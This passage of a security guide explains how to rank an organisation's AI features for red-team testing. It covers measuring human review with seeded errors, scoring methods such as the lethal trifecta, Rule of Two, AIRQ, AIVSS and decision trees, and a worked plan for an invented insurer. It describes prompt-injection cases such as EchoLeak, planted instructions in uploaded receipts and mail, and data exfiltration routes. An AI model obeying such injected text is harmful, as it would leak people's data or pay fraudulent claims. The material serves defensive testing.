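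Time per item is useful mainly for ruling out careful reading. At 240 words a minute, a 400-word letter takes 100 seconds to read. If the median approval takes six seconds, most reviewers aren't reading the letters. A median of two minutes is much weaker evidence that they are, since reviewers may have left the letter open while doing something else.

Seeded errors are the best test of human review because the tester knows the right answer. The ICO's *Human review* audit toolkit suggests a similar test called "mystery shopping", which uses deliberately misleading information. It also recommends logging overrides with reasons and keeping caseloads manageable. Seeded errors should resemble the harm the review is meant to stop, such as a changed bank account on an otherwise normal invoice. The software must cancel each seeded item even if the reviewer approves it. Management should tell staff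 that such tests happen, without saying when, and use the results to judge the process rather than to punish individuals.

A small number of seeded errors can give false confidence. If reviewers catch all 20, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence. Reviewers would have to catch about 60 errors without a miss to bring that limit down to 5%.

If the harm adds up item by item, the damage estimate can then be reduced by the measured catch rate. The invented CV screener in the earlier example cost the company $198,000 over 90 days. If recruiters caught 60% of the undeserved invitations before sending them, the loss would fall to about $79,000. With disclosure, a single missed message may be enough to cause the full harm. If 20 outgoing messages contain the same secret and a reviewer has an independent 90% chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one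 gets through is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Review is therefore a better reason to lower the rank of a feature that issues small credits than to lower the rank of one that could disclose a customer list.

Without such measurements, the tester should follow the rule for blank fields in the feature record and rank the feature as if nobody reviewed its output.

### The damage that remains

A feature can meet all four conditions and still cost the company money or embarrass it.

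The first problem is that an attacker can run up the company's bill. OWASP calls this risk unbounded consumption and moved it from tenth to sixth place this year. Invicti explains that the category now emphasises cost asymmetry, meaning that an attacker can trigger expensive computation while spending almost nothing. Suppose a normal answer from the FAQ bot costs one cent, but a long request that makes the model reason for minutes costs 50 cents. A script that sent 20,000 such requests a day would cost the company $30,000 over a three-day weekend. Counting requests doesn't solve this, because one request can cost 50 times as much as another. A spending cap of $300 a day would limit the loss to $900, but an attacker could use it up and leave honest visitors without a bot. Quotas for each visitor, which Infosecurity Magazine lists among OWASP's recommendations, make that harder.

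The bot can also make false statements in the company's name. A visitor who gets it to insult a competitor and posts a screenshot causes some embarrassment. The bot can do more harm, even without an attack, by telling honest customers the wrong refund period, because they may rely on it. The company can't assume that the model or its supplier will take the blame. The law firm Knights quotes UK regulators as warning businesses that if an AI agent does something illegal, "you will be responsible". A tester can ask the bot about prices, refunds and legal rights in several wordings and compare its answers with the published terms.

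Whether rendering is unsafe depends on the program that displays the answer. If a web page treats the model's output as code instead of plain text, the browser may run it. This usually affects the visitor who typed the request, so the damage seems small, but it grows if a support agent later opens the transcript in an internal tool, where the same code could run with the agent's access. The FAQ bot then fails the third condition, because its output reaches someone who didn't ask for it. The new OWASP list also covers command-line windows and code editors that interpret control characters in text, and programs that automatically load images and links. Testers can check all of these with harmless formatting.

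A leak of hidden instructions deserves a low rating if the instructions are ordinary, as they usually are. It becomes serious if a developer has put a password or access key in them. OWASP now calls this risk hidden context exposure, because the model's input also contains tool definitions and policy text that users don't see. OWASP rates its severity from informational to critical and advises developers to assume that users can discover all of the hidden context. HackerOne's example prices also vary, from $500 for non-sensitive instructions to $5,000 for hidden prompts or sensitive request headers. Searching the system prompt for credentials takes minutes and doesn't require an attack. If the search finds a database password, the damage an attack could do includes access to whatever that password opens, until someone removes it from the prompt and changes it.

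### Low-ranked features that gain access

A fair objection to this approach is that the lowest-ranked features often never get tested. For example, a team might run out of budget after testing the top five features. If the feature at the bottom gains a new connection six months later, nobody looks at it again because the spreadsheet still lists it as harmless.

Permissions do grow like this. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without asking for approval. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. Agents can also discover new tools while running if an outside service adds them, as Yan points out, so an agent's list of tools can change without anyone at the company editing it.

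A supplier can remove the human review too. On 14 August, Anthropic began making its automated check, instead of human approval of each action, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. An update dated 22 October announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans. If a company had ranked the coding tool low because developers approved each command, that reason could stop being true without the company changing a setting. The change may have made the tool safer, given how few dangerous commands the testers caught, but the company's record would be wrong and the tester would need to assess a different safeguard.

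Every feature should therefore get at least a short check, and a later part of the test plan sets its length. The check confirms that the four conditions hold in the running version, searches the hidden instructions for credentials, and tests the spending limit and how output is displayed. A change in the same conditions can also move a feature out of the lowest tier, the group that gets only the short check. If a feature gains a data source, a tool, a new recipient or a program that acts on its output, it leaves that tier until someone ranks it again. The same should happen if there is a change in who reviews its output, or whether anyone does.

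Triggers work only if someone notices the change, and comparing configuration files won't reveal a supplier's update that doesn't change them. A team can find out how much it is missing by testing one randomly chosen low-ranked feature in each round as thoroughly as a high-ranked one. If that test finds a mailbox connection that nobody recorded, the team should recheck the other low ranks before relying on them.

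## Methods for putting features in order

A team that has recorded its features, estimated their worst cases and tested its reviewers still needs a method for using that information to rank the features. The available methods range from three yes/no questions to formulas with a dozen inputs. Most were designed for other purposes, such as comparing products before a purchase or deciding how much to pay for a bug report, so a method that works well for its own purpose may still rank features poorly for testing.

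### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The quickest method is to look for a dangerous combination of capabilities. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside world

The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot used all three: the employee's files, a stranger's email and an image address that carried data out. Sometimes a single tool provides all three. Willison's example is GitHub's connector for AI agents, which could read private code, read issues that anyone can file, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private data.

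A tester can answer the three questions from the feature record in a few minutes. But the trifecta covers only data theft. The attackers who took over Instagram accounts needed the support assistant only to link a new email address to an account, not to reveal anything private.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. It states that an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

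- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state (alter something outside the conversation) or communicate externally

If an agent needs all three, Meta says it shouldn't run without supervision, either by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable check. Meta based its rule on a 2019 rule for programmers working on Google's Chromium browser, who may combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (*Chromium Docs*, quoted in Willison, 2025).

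Meta gives three ways a mailbox assistant could meet the rule. It could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could work in a test environment without real data, which removes B. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C. An agent may also change which of these properties it has partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web first and then lose outside communication before it opens internal systems.

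Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because "changing state" covers the harms that his trifecta leaves out. He then added to the post that Meta's diagram wrongly marks the combination of A and C as safe. For example, an agent with no private data might read public web pages and update a company's public help site, and an injection could make it show every customer a false refund policy. Meta acknowledges other limits, including users who confirm a warning without reading it, and describes the rule as a supplement to giving agents as few privileges as possible.

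A more basic problem with ranking by either screen is that it sorts features into only two groups. The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), a project that scores agents on sale or in public use, assessed 100 of them for the second quarter of 2026. It found the trifecta in 98, according to Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*. A hundred agents make 4,950 pairs, and only 196 contain one agent with the trifecta and one without, so the trifecta screen would help a team choose between two agents about 4% of the time.

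A company's own list would probably divide more evenly, since AIRQ leaves out products that only chat. A team with several FAQ bots and drafting tools could use the trifecta to separate them from its agents, but would still need another method for the agents, which are usually the features it most needs to rank. A sponsored article in SC Media by an author from the security company Sophos explains that so many agents have all three capabilities because people want an agent to read their data, understand outside information and act on both.

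The screens are more useful for changing a feature than for ranking it. If the owner can remove one of the three capabilities without spoiling the feature, removing it may take less time than testing the feature, and the tester can then rank what remains.

### AIRQ's blast-radius score

AIRQ goes further and gives each agent three scores, for attack surface (how easily someone could compromise it), blast radius and defences. Adversa AI, a security vendor, leads the project, and its *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* also lists contributors from organisations such as Cisco and CrowdStrike. A vendor has a commercial interest in how dangerous agents appear, but Adversa AI publishes the method in enough detail for others to repeat the arithmetic.

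The blast-radius score combines six capabilities, each graded from 0 to 4. The table shows the published scale applied to two invented features: a coding agent confined to one project, and a search tool for patient letters that can only read its own index.

| Capability | Weight | Grade 0 | Grade 4 | Coding agent | Patient letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | 20% | None | A shell with administrator rights, or a demonstrated way to get them | 2 | 0 |
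| Files | 15% | None | The whole file system, including stored credentials | 2 | 1 |
| Network | 20% | None | Unrestricted, with no protection for internal services | 2 | 0 |
| Credentials | 15% | None | Keys to servers and cloud accounts, or browser profiles | 1 | 0 |
| Acting alone | 15% | No autonomous actions | Fully autonomous, with no way to require approval | 2 | 0 |
| Deployment | 15% | None | Can publish software and change infrastructure | 1 | 0 |

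To get the score, the tester multiplies each grade by its weight, adds the results, divides by 4 and multiplies by 10. The coding agent's weighted sum is 1.70, which gives a score of 4.25, a medium blast radius. The patient letters come to 0.375, so they get the minimum score of 1.

The six factors don't measure how sensitive the data is or how many people it describes, so a system that could disclose hundreds of medical histories ranks at the very bottom. The factors suit coding agents and similar products, where the main danger is that an attacker takes control of a computer. A team that uses them for other features should add a factor for data or grade data separately.

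The factors also leave out how soon staff would notice an attack, which can make a large difference. According to Help Net Security, 38% of the agents could finish an irreversible action before any monitoring would plausibly react.

AIRQ's headline number is even less suitable for a test queue. It combines attack surface (A), blast radius (B) and defences (D) as follows:

AIRQ score = B × (A × D / 7 + 5) / (A + 5)

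A higher score is meant to be better, because the score measures how much capability a company can reasonably adopt. The formula therefore counts a large blast radius as a benefit. When D is 7, the level that Adversa AI considers adequate, the score equals B. An agent with this D and a blast radius of 2 scores 2, which is in the "Critical Risk" band. An agent with no defences and an attack surface and blast radius of 8 each scores 8 × 5 / 13, or about 3.1, which is in the milder "High Risk" band. A team that tested the lowest scores first would begin with the agent that could do less damage. It should sort instead by the blast-radius score, which Adversa AI's *Agent Rankings* lists separately.

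Adversa AI's grades also call for caution because they are based on public evidence about each product's default settings. An automated process uses AI models to produce the scores, and people check flagged results. A company may have connected the same product to its payroll or locked it down. Help Net Security reports that two configurations of one platform can differ more than whole classes of agents do, and that the project advises buyers to score each platform twice, once as shipped and once as configured. Only the score for the company's own configuration is relevant to ranking its features.

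The project also reports that tool execution explains 76% of the variation in blast radius. This is weaker support for ranking by tools than it seems, because some of it follows from the definitions. AIRQ's tool factor covers running code, access to files and exposed credentials, and the same three capabilities make up half of the blast-radius score.

### Ranking by outcome

HackerOne grades a reported flaw by what the attacker achieved. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty* gives these examples.

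| Severity | Example outcomes | Example reward |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The attacker changes another user's password, or plants content that misleads every user | $7,000 |
| High | The attacker changes another user's settings, or the assistant reveals hidden prompts or sensitive request headers | $5,000 |
| Medium | The attacker retrieves non-public documents, or calls restricted internal functions without changing anything | $1,500 |
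| Low | The assistant reveals non-sensitive instructions, or only the current user's own data | $500 |

A tester ranks features with such a table by finding the worst outcome each feature's permissions would allow. An assistant that can reset any customer's password is rated Critical, even if no one has attacked it yet. The method needs no formula, and a manager can check the result by reading one line. It also fits blast radius well, because the rating doesn't depend on how the attacker got in.

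The examples can mislead a team that copies them unchanged. Taken literally, they rate revealing a hidden prompt as High and retrieving non-public documents as only Medium. That order is wrong for a hospital if the documents are patient letters and the prompt is ordinary. HackerOne also lists broad disclosure of sensitive information under High, so a careful tester could move the letters up, but the table doesn't specify how many people must be affected for disclosure to count as broad.

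Bug bounty rewards aren't estimates of damage either. HackerOne advises companies to base rewards on the researcher's effort as well as the flaw's impact. Its recommended minimum for a Critical report rises from $5,000 to $10,000 when others have already tested the system extensively, although the flaw would do the same damage in both cases.

A company can fix most of this by writing its own examples, such as "discloses the records of more than 500 patients" or "changes the bank account of any supplier". Half a dozen examples per level should be enough. Most of the effort goes into getting the people who would deal with each outcome to agree on the order.

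### CVSS and OWASP's AIVSS

Security teams usually rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a score from 0 to 10. The rater records how an attacker could reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, and what a successful attack would do to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems. Version 4.0 rates damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems connected to it.

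OWASP has built a scoring system for AI agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), on top of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). AIVSS, now at version 0.8, exists because an agent can make an ordinary flaw worse. For example, a database flaw that exposes some records in a passive reporting tool could let an autonomous agent read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

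AIVSS starts from the flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to ten properties of the agent. Each property gets a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column shows OWASP's scores for one of its worked examples.

| Property | Scores 0 | Scores 1 | Goal-manipulation example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 0.5 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad and powerful | 0 |
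| Language | Structured input only | Natural language drives tool use and planning | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Broad information drives its decisions | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Results vary widely, with weak limits | 1 |
| Opacity | Every decision is traceable | Nobody can tell why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory lasts across sessions | 1 |
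| Identity | One fixed account | Can take on other roles | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Complex coordination with other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 1 |
| **Factor sum** | | | **6.5** |

The tester then makes two calculations. The first gives the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS), the amount by which the agent's properties raise the CVSS score:

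AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown a working attack, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP's default is 0.97. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or missing protection, 0.83 for partial protection, and 0.67 for strong, validated protection. The default is 1.00.

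In the goal-manipulation example, an attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers without alerting anyone. The attack is difficult and the direct damage is small, so the CVSS score is 2.1 (Low).

(10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

(2.1 + 4.98) × 1.00 = 7.08

The result rounds to 7.1, which is High. The tool factor is zero, so the increase comes from properties such as natural language, variable results and long memory. These can make an attack harder to prevent or notice, and a long memory can make it last. But they give the attacker no new data to read or systems to change. As an estimate of blast radius, 7.1 is too high for an assistant whose worst effect is inaccurate answers, unless someone relies on those answers for something important.

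The High label also depends on a doubtful half-point for language. On OWASP's scale, an agent scores 1 when natural language drives its use of tools, and 0.5 when natural language is used only for questions and answers. The assistant in the example uses no relevant tools. If the tester gives it 0.5 instead of 1, the factor sum falls to 6.0 and the result to 6.7, which is Medium.

The scale for tools has a different problem, which is that read-only tools score zero, the same as no tools. The network agent that could reveal a map of the network would get no increase for what it can read, and neither would a search tool that can open every patient's file. The CVSS score alone would have to account for the disclosure.

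### Why so many AIVSS scores come out high

OWASP publishes ten worked examples, one for each of its main agent risks. Their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, with three Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. After the AIVSS calculation, the scores range from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven Critical and three High.

Part of the reason is that OWASP picked serious scenarios and assumed weak protection in all of them. The rest is in the formula. If *k* stands for the factor sum divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier, the score before mitigation is

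10*k* + (1 − *k*) × CVSS.

In the goal-manipulation example, *k* is about 0.63, so the agent's properties contribute 6.3 points whatever the flaw is, and each CVSS point adds only 0.37. With a factor sum of 7.5 and OWASP's default values, even a trivial flaw scores at least 7.3, so every flaw in such an agent is rated High or Critical.

OWASP warns that the scores are ordinal, which means they give an order but don't measure how far apart two items are. It advises against averaging them and recommends treating scores within a band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equal. A team that follows this advice with the ten examples gets one group of seven and one of three, with no way to rank the seven. The plain CVSS bands would divide the same examples into four groups. Those groups might be worse, since CVSS ignores what the agent can do with a flaw, but testers need some way to tell the top features apart.

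The mitigation factor can change the order more than the damage does. The highest possible score with strong protection is 10 × 0.67, or 6.7, so a feature that could empty the company's bank account would be Medium at most. OWASP calls the value provisional and says testers should assume weak protection unless they can show otherwise. A team that instead accepts the owner's description of the protection could move its most dangerous feature down one or two bands.

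Another limitation of AIVSS is that it scores vulnerabilities that someone has already found, but a team decides what to test first before it knows the vulnerabilities. The team could make up a likely flaw for each feature and score that, but the score would depend on the flaw it chose. It would also have to leave the threat multiplier at the default. Otherwise, untested features would count as having only theoretical flaws and would get the lowest scores.

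The method is more useful after the tests, when the team has a list of findings and must decide what to repair first. When most of a score comes from the agent's properties, OWASP recommends restricting the agent rather than patching the individual flaw, for example by giving it fewer tools or a shorter memory. This is sensible, because another flaw will probably turn up in the same agent. To decide how thoroughly to test a system before release, OWASP proposes a committee that classifies it as High, Moderate or Low risk, using the scores and its own judgement.

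### Decision trees in the style of SSVC

Scoring formulas add and multiply quantities that have little in common, such as memory and the number of other agents. A decision tree avoids this. The tester answers a few questions in a fixed order, and each combination of answers leads to a stated action.

The best-known example in security is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which aims to avoid one-size-fits-all solutions, according to the *SSVC* project page. CISA (2022) published a version for known software flaws with five inputs: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, its technical impact, whether attackers can automate the attack, how important the affected system is to the organisation's mission, and the effect on public well-being. These inputs determine which of four outcomes applies. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* recommends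 fixing "Track" and "Track*" flaws on the normal schedule, with closer monitoring for "Track*". It recommends fixing "Attend" flaws sooner and involving supervisors, and fixing "Act" flaws as soon as possible and involving senior leaders as well.

An outcome such as "Attend" is an instruction, unlike a score of 7.1, and nobody can average it with another outcome by mistake. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre, helped to create the method. Its *What is SSVC?* offers separate decision trees for software suppliers, organisations that deploy the software, and those that coordinate reports about it. It also explains that "Defer" means not acting at present, rather than never acting.

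OWASP is working on a decision tree for assessing agents, to be used alongside AIVSS. A draft from CERT/CC combines the state of exploitation with an overall level of agentic impact. The highest impact level covers threats to public safety, critical infrastructure or the survival of the organisation. The state of exploitation applies only to a known flaw, so a team that wants to use a tree to order its test queue has to replace the question about exploitation.

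A short tree for ranking features can use damage, exposure and human review. Damage needs three classes:

- **Severe:** nobody can undo the harm, and it affects many people or the whole organisation, or it could injure someone.
- **Serious:** the harm to one person or customer is lasting, or the harm is wider but the organisation can undo it at considerable cost.
- **Limited:** someone can put it right quickly and cheaply.

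Each organisation has to choose its own dollar limits for financial loss. It should apply them to the total lost before anyone notices, so that thousands of small credits don't count as a limited loss. Exposure is high (level 3 or 4 on the exposure scale) if outsiders can put text in front of the model. Review counts only if software enforces it and the reviewers have passed a test with seeded errors.

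The tester first finds the features that meet all four conditions for the lowest rank. These features go into tier 4 and get the short check. The table covers all the remaining features.

| Damage | Can outsiders add text? | Proven review? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Yes | Makes no difference | 1 |
| Severe | No | No | 1 |
| Severe | No | Yes | 2 |
| Serious | Yes | No | 2 |
| Serious | Yes | Yes | 3 |
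| Serious | No | Makes no difference | 3 |
| Limited | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | 3 |

Features in Tier 1 are tested first and most deeply. For example, a support assistant that can change the recovery address on any account belongs in Tier 1 as soon as the tester knows that the public can use it. Review doesn't change the tier in the top row because outsiders can try repeatedly, and a single mistake by a reviewer may let an attack succeed.

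The tree gives damage priority over exposure because success rates are harder to establish than permissions. A feature with serious potential damage can share a tier with one whose potential damage is severe, but can't rank above it. Within a tier, the tester sorts features by damage and then by exposure, highest first.

No standards body has tested these classes. The result depends heavily on where an organisation draws the line between serious and severe, so two nearly equal features on either side of it may end up in different tiers. The tester can check for this by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the tier changes. If a feature stays in tier 1 whether or not its review works, nobody needs to measure the review before the test. If one doubtful answer moves a feature from tier 1 to tier 3, the tester should settle that answer first.

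### Expected loss

Unlike tiers and scores, expected loss is in dollars, so a team can compare it with the price of a test or with the expected loss from an unpatched server. It also handles small, frequent losses well. If the inputs were reliable, it would be the best method for most features.

Estimates of attack likelihood are seldom reliable. Published success rates depend on the model and the test, and few records show how often real attackers try. According to SC Media, the best-known cases are still mostly research demonstrations, and there has been no widely understood disaster at the scale of a whole enterprise. Estimates of how well defences work are also weak. Help Net Security reports that 83% of the defences claimed for the agents in AIRQ lacked independent verification.

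Two invented features show what this uncertainty does to a ranking.

| Feature | Chance of a successful attack in a year | Damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox assistant | 0.1% to 10% | $500,000 to $5 million | $500 to $500,000 |
| Refund assistant | 20% to 80% | $20,000 to $100,000 | $4,000 to $80,000 |

The range for the mailbox assistant contains the whole range for the refund assistant, so the calculation doesn't settle the order. The geometric mean is about $16,000 for the mailbox assistant and $18,000 for the refund assistant, which puts the refund assistant slightly ahead. A spreadsheet showing only those two figures would look precise, but a small change in one guess would reverse the order.

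Ranking by damage puts the mailbox assistant first, which is preferable here for two reasons. A company may be able to absorb $100,000 in false refunds but not a one-time loss of $5 million, and an average doesn't show this difference. Attackers are also likely to put more effort into the mailbox if they learn what it contains, so the low end of its probability range is the least reliable number in the table.

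Expected loss is more dependable when a team uses it to find a break-even point. Suppose a test of the mailbox assistant costs $15,000 and has a 50% chance of finding and closing the weakness an attacker would use. If a successful attack would cost $1.5 million, the test pays for itself within a year when

0.5 × *p* × $1,500,000 > $15,000,

which means when *p* is above 2%. The team no longer has to estimate *p*. It only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 2%, and people can often agree on that even when their estimates differ widely.

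### Ten features or a thousand

The methods differ in how much work they take as well as in what they measure.

| Method | What it needs | What it outputs | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal trifecta | Three yes/no answers | Whether an injection could steal data | Nearly every agent gets a yes, and it leaves out harmful changes |
| Rule of Two | Three yes/no answers | Whether an agent needs supervision | Two of the properties can be enough for serious harm |
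| AIRQ blast radius | Six graded capabilities | A score from 1 to 10 | It leaves out how sensitive the data is |
| HackerOne's outcome table | The worst outcome that permissions allow | One of four levels | The examples may not fit the organisation |
| AIVSS | A known flaw, its CVSS score and ten properties | A score from 0 to 10 and a band | High scores bunch together, and claimed protection can hide damage |
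| Decision tree | Damage, exposure and review | A tier | Much depends on the line between damage classes |
| Expected loss | A probability and a cost | Dollars | Guesses can look like measurements |

With ten features, a team can rank them mostly by discussion. It describes each feature's worst realistic case in one sentence, uses the tree to sort the features into tiers, and then directly compares the features within each tier. Ten features make only 45 pairs, so even comparing every pair would take an hour and a half at two minutes each. If two features remain close, a rough expected-loss estimate may show which assumption the team disagrees about. A numerical score would add little, because everyone can keep all ten cases in mind.

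That doesn't work for a thousand features. Even an efficient sorting procedure would need about 8,500 comparisons, or roughly seven weeks of full-time work at the same pace. The team needs a program that applies the decision tree to the feature records, which requires people to have filled in the fields in a consistent form. The program can replace the judgement about damage with fixed rules. For example, it could class a feature as severe if it can run code outside a sandbox, grant access, move money above a set limit, or read regulated data about 500 or more people. Blank fields would get the worse value, as in a small inventory.

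Large inventories also contain many near-copies. If 300 departments use the same assistant with the same kinds of permission, the team can test one design and rank it by the copy with the widest access. For widely sold agents, AIRQ's published scores may help fill gaps until someone checks the company's own configuration. People then need to compare only the tier 1 features by hand.

Fixed rules will misplace some features, and the list is too long for anyone to spot the errors by reading it. Suppose the program puts 900 features below tier 1, but 18 of them belong in tier 1. If the team rechecks 30 of the 900 at random, it has about a 46% chance of finding at least one of the 18. Rechecking 150 raises that to about 96%. When the team finds one, it should correct the rule that misplaced it and run the program again, because that rule has probably misplaced others.

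## A worked ranking and test plan for eight features

This section uses an invented health insurer with 1.2 million members, eight AI features and 30 tester-days (two testers for three weeks). All its figures are illustrative. The insurer counts damage as severe if a successful attack could cost it $250,000 or more before anyone notices, disclose the regulated records of 500 or more people, make it lose control of its live systems, or injure someone.

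### The eight records

The table shortens each record to the fields that affect the ranking.

| Feature | What it reads | What it can do unaided | Credential | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims agent | Claim forms, receipts and the claimant's policy | Pay claims of up to $2,000 | Its own payment account | 3: members upload receipts |
| Member assistant | Plans, claims, contact details and uploaded bills | Answer the member | One shared account that opens all 1.2 million members' records | 3: any member can use it |
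| Medical-record search | Letters and test results for 400,000 members | Answer staff | One account for the whole index, with an untested permission filter | 3: clinics send in letters |
| Coding agent | The company's code and staff tickets | Run commands | Secrets that can publish to live systems | 2: staff only |
| Staff email assistant | The user's mailbox | Search mail and write drafts | The employee's own token, without permission to send | 4: anyone can send an email |
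| CV screening | CVs and job descriptions | Score applicants | None | 4: anyone can apply |
| Public FAQ bot | Published help pages | Answer the visitor | None | 4: anyone can use it |
| Marketing drafting tool | What the employee types | Write a draft for that employee | None | 2: staff only |

### Running the records through the tree

The decision tree uses damage, exposure and proven human review to put each feature in a tier.

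| Feature | Damage | Can outsiders add text? | Proven review? | Tier | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member assistant | Severe | Yes | No | 1 | 7 |
| Claims agent | Severe | Yes | No | 1 | 7 |
| Medical-record search | Severe | Yes | No | 1 | 5 |
| Coding agent | Severe | No | No | 1 | 5 |
| Staff email assistant | Serious | Yes | No | 2 | 3 |
| CV screening | Serious | Yes | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| Public FAQ bot | Meets all four conditions for the lowest rank | | | 4 | 0.5 |
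| Marketing drafting tool | Meets all four conditions for the lowest rank | | | 4 | 0.5 |

The four features in tier 1 could do such different kinds of damage that the insurer can't confidently say which could do the most, so it divides the testing days by exposure. Any member can question the assistant or file a claim, and can try again after a failure, so these two features get seven days each. Only staff use the record search and the coding agent. A clinic could plant text in a letter, but it wouldn't see the answers. The member assistant goes first because the insurer may recover some stolen money but can't recall disclosed records.

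Nobody has tested the record search's permission filter, so the insurer ranks the feature as if it had none. If the filter works, an attacker could extract much less data, but a false allergy in a planted letter could still mislead a nurse who advises members.

The coding agent would fall to tier 2 if the insurer could show that its developers stop dangerous commands when asked to approve them. Nobody has measured how many they would stop. Anthropic's paid testers missed most dangerous commands, so the insurer shouldn't assume that its own developers do better.

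CV screening has the opposite result. An attack could deny an honest applicant a job, which is serious, but a recruiter reads every CV and the software sends nothing until she decides. She also sees the text given to the model, including anything hidden in the file. When the insurer seeded 60 errors, the recruiters stopped all of them.

### The claims agent's $500,000

An attacker uploads a receipt for treatment that never took place. It may contain hidden text telling the model to approve the claim, or it may just be a good forgery. Suppose the attacker controls 50 member accounts and files one forged claim a day through each. Every claim is for $2,000, the most the agent can pay on its own. Finance compares total payouts with its forecast once a week, so nobody notices for five working days.

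50 × $2,000 × 5 = $500,000

That is twice the insurer's limit for severe damage. The calculation assumes every claim succeeds, but the loss would still reach the limit if half of them failed.

A daily comparison would reduce the estimate to $100,000, but that may not justify tier 2 because the attacker could slow down. Five forged claims a day would add only $10,000 to payouts, which finance could mistake for ordinary variation. If this continued until an audit 250 working days later, the loss would be $2.5 million.

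Staff also have to check individual claims to limit the slow attack. Suppose they check a random 2% of paid claims each day and recognise any forgery they see. At five forgeries a day, they would find the first after about ten days on average, when the loss would be around $100,000. The agent stays in tier 1 until both checks are in place and shown to work, after which the insurer could reasonably move it to tier 2.

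### The close call

The staff email assistant could belong in tier 1 or tier 2, depending on how much damage an attack could do. Anyone can send it text, and nobody checks its actions before it takes them. The insurer has turned it off for claims and clinical staff, whose mail is full of medical details. A search for member numbers in the other 600 mailboxes found that the fullest one contains information identifying 340 members, mostly by name and policy number. That is below the limit of 500 people, so the damage counts as serious and the decision tree puts the assistant in tier 2.

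The argument for tier 1 is that an attacker can send the same email to all 600 employees, and two successes could expose more than 500 members. But the assistant can't send mail, and the only known way for data to leave is through a link that the employee has to click.

The insurer puts the assistant in tier 2 but spends the first half-day of its test looking for ways to get data out. If the testers find one that works without a click, the insurer immediately moves the assistant to tier 1 and gives its test one day from each of the two seven-day tests.

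### Giving the member assistant each user's own token

Before testing starts, someone asks why the member assistant needs an account that can open every member's records. It doesn't need one, so the developers change it to pass on each member's own token, as the safer version of the shop's assistant does.

An attacker who wants another member's claims now has to persuade that member to upload a fake clinic bill with hidden instructions, and has to repeat this for each victim. The damage falls from severe to serious, but outsiders can still add text and nobody reviews the answers, so the assistant moves to tier 2. Its test now takes three days instead of seven.

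| Feature | Tier before | Days before | Tier after | Days after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims agent | 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Medical-record search | 1 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Coding agent | 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Staff email assistant | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Member assistant | 1 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| CV screening | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Public FAQ bot | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Marketing drafting tool | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |

Two of the four spare days go to the record search, which is now the easiest way to reach many members' medical details. The coding agent gets one, because anyone who can publish to live systems could undo the token change. The last goes to the email assistant, whose rank is the least certain.

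### Remove needless access before testing it

If each exposed record costs the insurer $10 in letters and support calls, one successful attack with the shared account could cost $12 million. Seven days of testing might find and close half of the weaknesses an attacker would use, which would roughly halve the expected loss. The token change would reduce the loss by more than any plausible test result could, because a successful attack would then expose only one member's records and cost $10.

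Help Net Security similarly recommends first reducing the riskiest agents' permissions, revoking stale access, assigning each agent an owner and documenting its purpose. This is advice rather than a measured result, but the arithmetic supports it whenever the access is unnecessary.

Removing access also takes work. If two developers need a week for the token change, the insurer spends ten developer-days to save four tester-days, so the reason to make the change is to reduce the loss from an attack rather than to save labour. The coding agent probably doesn't need its publishing secrets, since a separate release job could hold them, but the developers expect that change to take three months. An attacker could use the secrets in the meantime, so the test goes ahead.

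The testers still have to check that the removal worked. For the member assistant, they confirm that the old shared account no longer gives access to anything and that no other feature was using it. Once the coding agent no longer has its secrets, they check whether the release job loads any files the agent can write, as in the Cline incident.

The claims agent is different because it has to pay claims. The insurer can limit how much the agent pays and how long a problem goes unnoticed, but it can't remove the agent's access to payments without removing the feature. Tester-days are best spent on this kind of access.

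### What each tier buys

| Tier | Days per feature | What the test includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 7 | Every severe outcome in the record, attacks adapted over several days, combinations of tools, and whether staff notice |
| 2 | 3 to 4 | The worst one or two outcomes, with about a day of adapted attacks |
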